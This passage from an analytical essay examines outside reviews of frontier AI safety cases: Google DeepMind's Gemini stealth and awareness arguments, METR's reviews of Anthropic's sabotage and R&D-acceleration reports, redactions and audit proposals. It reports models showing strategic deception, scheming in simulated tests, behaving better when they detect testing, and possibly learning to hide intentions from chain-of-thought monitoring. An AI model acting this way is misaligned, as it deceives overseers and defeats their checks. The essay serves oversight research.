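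Some of the criticisms are about form, such as the reviewers' objection that the case doesn't follow guidance on CAE notation. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, which uses that notation. A developer can depart from a method and still have a good argument, so these criticisms deserve less weight than the CrowdStrike example or the overlap between the awareness tests.

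The main reason to doubt that the review was fair is that it held what may have been a research document to the standard for a deployment decision. Google DeepMind's safety framework gives some support for treating the document as research. The September 2025 version describes the company's capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. But the company also cited the safety case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

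Google then used the same reasoning for a later model, Gemini 3 Pro. Outside evaluators found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google concluded in November 2025 that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was "insufficiently capable of stealth and situational awareness". An earlier version of the model had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven awareness challenges. Google was now using the original paper's argument to judge a real finding about a released model, so a strict review is appropriate whatever the paper's purpose was.

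The finding about Gemini 3 Pro also concerns a limit on the safety case's scope that the reviewers noticed at the start but didn't pursue. The safety case covers what a model can do, not its propensity, meaning how inclined it is to misbehave. Propensity doesn't matter if an inability argument is sound, but when the evidence of inability is weak, a decision-maker also needs to know how the model tends to behave. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and up to 8% when an automated tester tried to provoke it. Gemini sometimes recognised that it was being tested and usually behaved more safely when it did, so these figures could understate its propensity to misbehave.

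Google DeepMind has since made stealth and situational awareness a "tracked capability level" in version 3.1 of its framework, dated 17 April 2026, just before the review appeared. When a model reaches this level, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside Google. It can accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough or if the model is very unlikely to have the necessary propensities. These assessments address part of the reviewers' concern about internal use. But the framework calls for a safety case only at the higher, critical levels, so a model could gain both of the abilities that Gemini 2.5 Pro supposedly lacked without the company being required to write a new safety case.

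## Checking claims against evidence the public cannot see

Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" in Google DeepMind's safety case meant use by one laboratory or by all of Google. Someone with access to the company could have settled this by asking. Developers have begun to give a few outsiders that kind of access, usually on the condition that some of what they learn stays private. Readers of their reviews can see the conclusions but not all of the evidence behind them.

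Suppose an AI developer doesn't publish the evidence for a safety claim but shows it to an outside reviewer, who reports that the claim is true. Readers who rely on that report should ask whether the reviewer saw all the evidence, who paid for the review, and whether the developer could have blocked publication. If the developer redacted parts of the report, readers also need to know whether those parts could affect the conclusion.

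### What private access adds

One of the best-documented private reviews is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its own teams, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold.

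METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalises a model for writing about bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and innocent-looking reasoning is then weaker evidence of good aims. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report to correct the error, which a reader of the published report could not have found.

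To check the other answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. This is weak confirmation, since one employee knows only part of a company's work and people with doubts may not volunteer.

| Kind of access | What METR learned from it | What it leaves open |
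|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | How Anthropic's own staff had criticised the 2025 report | Whether the documents describe the models accurately |
| Answers from staff | Training pressure on the chain of thought might not have been negligible | Whether staff overlooked or left out anything else |
| Raw results | A summary of a 2026 staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no" | Whether the survey asked the right questions |
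| Internal models | Anthropic's progress looks faster when its unreleased models are included | Whether higher test scores mean better research |

A reviewer may also see figures that the public can't but still have to take the company's word for them. For example, Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more effective computing power it had used to train Opus 4 than to train an earlier model, but METR couldn't directly check them.

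### What a public review should disclose

METR assessed Anthropic's redactions in 2025 by asking what Anthropic had removed, whether its public reasons justified the removal, whether it had struck a reasonable balance between secrecy and the public interest, and whether any of the missing information affected METR's verdict on a claim.

METR found that Anthropic had marked every redaction in place and had sound reasons for each. Of the redacted information, only the estimates of computing power and some details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 were material to METR's assessment. From this, readers can see which conclusions they are partly taking on trust, such as the conclusion that the report's argument also covers Opus 4.1. They would learn much less from the amount of text removed, because a short redaction can matter more than a long one.

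As with an audit card, readers need to know the scope of a review, the reviewers' access and whether the company could block, delay or edit the text. A review based on private evidence should also disclose:

1. *Refusals:* what the company declined to show the reviewers.
2. *Funding:* who paid them, and what else they received from the company.
3. *Redactions:* what kind of information is missing and why.
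4. *Dependence:* which conclusions would change if the reviewers had only the public evidence.

METR adopted a minimum version of the last two in its approach to risk assessment, dated 14 October 2026. In its November reviews of Anthropic, it had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR takes no payment for evaluating companies' models, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (credit for using their models). Both facts belong in a review, because free access can make an evaluator dependent on the companies even without payment.

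### METR's reviews claim by claim

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments about risk and agreed with the overall conclusion more often than with the reasoning. The table covers four rounds of review. R&D means research and development.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | What the verdict relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Agrees, with three significant issues | The report, private documents and answers from staff |
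| October 2025 | Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mostly agrees | The same |
| March 2026 | Catastrophic risk from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agrees, but finds several subclaims weak | The report, private material and weeks of public use without a major incident |
| May 2026 | Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automating R&D is very low | Agrees, but finds that the report doesn't adequately support the claim | Tests and experience since the model's release |
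| November 2026 | Catastrophic risk from automated R&D with the models of 15 July is low | Agrees | A private version of the report and extensive internal data |
| November 2026 | Those models had not crossed the early warning threshold | Thinks it plausible that they had | The same |

In the 2025 review, METR rated each major claim on whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether the reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed. The second row of the table shows why separate ratings are useful. METR had enough information about the claim that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but objected to how Anthropic used the claim. Hiding a bad motive might be a simple task, because a model could learn in training never to put the motive into words. The claim could therefore be true without showing that the model's visible reasoning was honest.

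The review also changed the report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had fixed many of the original issues, though some in the final version were new.

METR was more critical in March 2026. It was mainly concerned that Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognised a test, which would weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It was more confident in its agreement because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

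In May, METR found that the survey of 16 staff behind Anthropic's argument on automated R&D provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. It agreed because later tests, and the lack of public reports of automated research, indicated that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough.

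In both reviews, METR's agreement rested partly on evidence that didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. A month of public use without incident is evidence about risk, but a company can't use it to justify the release that made it possible. Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but that doesn't mean it had shown this before the release. Reviewers should therefore record separately whether the report supported a claim at the time and whether they now believe it.

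Readers also need to know which version of a report METR's verdict covers. In March and May, METR reviewed both an original report and a proposed revision, and gave its verdict on the original. Someone who read the revised report alongside that verdict might look for faults that Anthropic had already fixed.

The reviews cover different models and dangers, so the change from "very low" in May to "low" in November can't show how fast one risk grew. In the summary of its 2025 review, METR agreed that the sabotage risk from both models was "low", but later in the review it agreed that the risk from internal use of Opus 4 was "very low". Anthropic treats these as different ratings, so anyone comparing reviews should quote the exact claim.

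### Why November needs two verdicts

A car's fuel light might come on with enough petrol left for another 50 km. A driver 5 km from home is unlikely to run out on the way, but the light still means she should fill up soon. A passenger who asked only whether they would get home would miss the warning.

An early warning threshold has the same purpose. In Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about METR's findings, the threshold is the point at which AI lets Anthropic make two years of research progress in one year. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

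The two claims therefore lead to different decisions. Low catastrophic risk is a reason to let existing work continue, but if the threshold has been crossed, Anthropic needs the extra precautions even though the risk is still low. Readers told only that "METR agrees with Anthropic" would miss the disagreement about whether those precautions were due, while readers told that "METR thinks Anthropic crossed a danger line" could wrongly conclude that METR considered the models highly dangerous.

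METR limited both verdicts to the models that existed on 15 July, and "plausible" is weaker than "probable". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in November. After reading METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Her statement covers the period up to November, so it could be right even if the July models fell short of the threshold.

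### Two estimates of how fast research is accelerating

METR published a second document on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that six weeks before, Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at "at least" 1.5 times. The figures would show that research had accelerated from 1.5 to 2 times its old speed in six weeks only if both measured the same thing.

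The estimates of Anthropic's progress differ because they measure speed-ups against different baselines. Similarly, a cyclist with a new electric motor could compare her speed with last year's, or with how fast she would ride today without the motor. If she has also been training, the first comparison will show a larger speed-up.

| Estimate | Compared with | Causes included |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report: significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast | The same research without AI | AI only |
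| Opus 5.5 card, as thezvi summarises it: at least 1.5 times | Not specified in the summary | Not specified in the summary |
| METR's analysis of test scores: 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | Growth in scores before October 2025 | All |
| METR's overall judgement: about 2 times (plausibly 1.3 or 3) | March 2024 to October 2025 | All |
| Staff using Anthropic's best internal model: about 12 times | Their own work without AI | AI only |

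The first row comes from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The last row comes from informal polls and interviews described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR's best guess, according to Rodriguez, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. This makes it possible to convert one kind of estimate into the other. Let r be the present rate of progress as a multiple of the old one, and s the share of the increase that comes from AI. Without AI, progress would run at 1 + (1 − s)(r − 1) times the old rate, so AI makes research faster by a factor of

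r / (1 + (1 − s)(r − 1)).

If r is 2 and s is 0.8, this comes to 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7. So progress at twice the old rate would mean that research is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. With the same share for AI, the factor is about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.1 at the high end. These figures assume that AI gave no help before October 2025. Any earlier help would make them higher.

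METR's estimate is therefore compatible with "at least 1.5 times" on either definition, and the two figures don't show that anything changed between September and October. The choice of definition matters more for the early warning threshold. If the threshold means twice the old rate of progress from all causes, METR's central estimate for October is at the threshold. If AI alone must double the speed, the central estimate is below the threshold, though the upper end of the range is above it. Claims about the threshold should include which comparison is being used.

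A better check is to compare two results from the same method. According to thezvi, an analysis of Anthropic's test scores in the card for one of its Haiku models gave about 1.7 times, and adding newer internal models raised this to about 1.9. Because the public can't use those models, no outsider could have reproduced the increase from public data alone.

The figure of 12 times is also consistent with the others, because a researcher's own tasks can speed up more than the whole company does. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the total time would fall to 0.45 + 0.55 / 12 ≈ 0.5, and research would go about twice as fast. The figure may still be unreliable, because people are often poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help, and METR describes such reports as challenging to interpret.

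METR's estimate could be too high. Chan and Huamani report two of METR's caveats in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. The acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or language model can grade, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the acceleration.

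Readers can't fully check the central estimate. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The public version omits most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so the factor of 1.7 above is no better supported than METR's judgement about that share.

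### Anthropic's embedded reviewers

Anthropic announced a closer arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The arrangement is separate from the November assessment, which started earlier under its own terms.

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over publication |
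|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers and one structured interview | Review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic changed nothing |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | A right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic did neither |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal test scores, training metrics, staff surveys and about 15 interviews | A right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic used it heavily |
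| Embedded team, since October 2026 | Access close to that of an employee | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance |

Jurkovic and colleagues described the misalignment review as "relatively lightweight" and disclosed the veto at the start. That disclosure helps readers judge the review, but they can't tell from it whether a company has ever vetoed another review.

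The new arrangement removes that problem for METR but not for every evaluator. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only organisation in the top tier.

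News reports differ on an important detail of METR's terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture among the things Anthropic can redact from METR's publications. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the same three as information that employees may not share with METR at all. Both could be true, but METR can tell the public whether withheld information matters only if it has seen that information, and otherwise only Anthropic can.

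METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. If the categories are as narrow as the reports suggest, the embedded team should be able to publish much of the kind of evidence Anthropic removed in November, such as how staff use AI in their research.

OpenAI has run its own pilot with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, in which the reviewers received non-public information under agreed terms for access and publication.

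### Proposals for stronger checks

These arrangements are hard to compare because "independent review" can mean anything from a week of reading to permanent access. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems (AAL-1) to continuous verification that could withstand an attempt by the company to deceive the auditors (AAL-4).

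The levels rate the rigour of an audit, not the safety of a model, so a rigorous audit of a dangerous model would still rate highly. METR's 2025 review would probably be near the bottom of the scale, because it covered a fixed period and relied heavily on Anthropic's answers. The embedded team is closer to continuous verification, but ongoing access alone wouldn't guarantee that it could detect determined deception. If reviewers published the level with each verdict, readers could better see how much the result depended on the company's honesty.

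Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, made a different kind of proposal in August 2026. In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, she proposes ways to confirm which system a developer tested and to replay the tests without disclosing everything about them. As an illustration, a scheme with those aims could work like this:

1. Before a test, the developer publishes hashes of the model's weights, system prompt, filters and test questions, but not the files themselves.
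2. The developer runs the test and publishes the score.
3. An approved reviewer goes to a secure computer, checks that the files there match the published hashes and runs the test again.
4. The reviewer publishes only whether the files matched and whether the new score was close enough to the old one.

Because a model's answers vary between runs, the developer and reviewer would have to agree in advance on how closely the replayed results must match the originals. Several reviewers could replay the same test, so the public wouldn't have to rely on a single organisation.

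This would confirm a claim such as "this version refused 94% of these requests". It wouldn't show that the requests resembled real misuse, or that users receive the version in the files. It also wouldn't have resolved the main uncertainties in METR's acceleration assessment. Much of the evidence there had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. A second team could recheck the test scores and get the same 1.9, yet disagree with the first about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

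### Trusted reviewers or public evidence

Ajeya Cotra thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), written in a personal capacity, she welcomes outside evaluators but points out that an auditor needs something definite to audit. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

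An evaluator in this position has to rely on judgement. Cotra objects that safety standards can't develop from judgements that nobody else can examine. A building inspector can work in private because engineers have spent decades arguing in public about how much weight a beam can bear. No comparable body of knowledge exists for loss of control, and researchers would need to see one another's evidence to build one.

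In its acceleration assessment, published six weeks later, METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. The case for publishing more is especially strong here because the experts with access were uncertain, and other researchers might have noticed an explanation that both METR and Anthropic missed.

Anthropic replies that publishing details of its safety work could help malicious actors, and that information about computing power and training is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepts that the November redactions make METR's work harder to check. But in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. If acceleration is dangerous, publishing that information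 could increase the danger.

This argument is strong for training methods and much weaker for broad findings that competitors couldn't copy. A rival couldn't learn how to achieve the speed-up from METR's estimate that AI causes about 80% of it. The commercial and safety reasons also often apply to the same information, so readers can't tell which one led to a particular redaction. A reviewer who has read the redacted text can help by commenting on the reasons for removing it, and the embedded team's terms allow this.

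Giving a reviewer access can also complement publishing for everyone. METR could use private evidence to reach a verdict now, while Anthropic published as much as possible about the methods and left out the sensitive values. thezvi goes further and supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would show the evidence to people the company hadn't chosen. Anthropic has promised its own report on the speed of its research, including where it stands in relation to its safety policy, but this won't replace independent access to the underlying data.

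Doubts about independence remain even if a reviewer takes no money from the developer. Chan and Huamani report that METR relies on donations, so it doesn't need Anthropic's fees. But it couldn't do this work without Anthropic's cooperation, and a reviewer who expects to need access next year has a reason to avoid a bitter dispute now. For the acceleration assessment, METR worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who collected data and did some of the analysis. The two researchers probably understood the data better than anyone else, but their choices could have shaped what METR saw.

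METR's reviews in May and November are some evidence against these worries, since they would be unlikely if METR approved whatever Anthropic wrote. But the reviews don't show what METR would do if a critical finding threatened a major release or METR's own access.

Anthropic compares its embedded reviewers to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't choose its examiners or decide whether to have any. Anthropic chose to invite METR, and SB 53 doesn't require such an audit.

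Critics also question whether the team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that with employee-level access, the team has as many documents to read as an employee would, and that it also has to design its own tests. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, replies that companies rarely allow this much scrutiny and hopes that it becomes standard.

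Krell is right about complete coverage. Suppose a company has 1,000 incident reports, three of which reveal a serious fault. Reviewers who read a random 5% have only about a 14% chance of seeing any of the three (1 − 0.95³). They can do much better by choosing what to read, as METR did when it asked about training pressure on the chain of thought. A list of the claims a release depends on would help them choose, and they should publish the claims on that list that they didn't have time to check.
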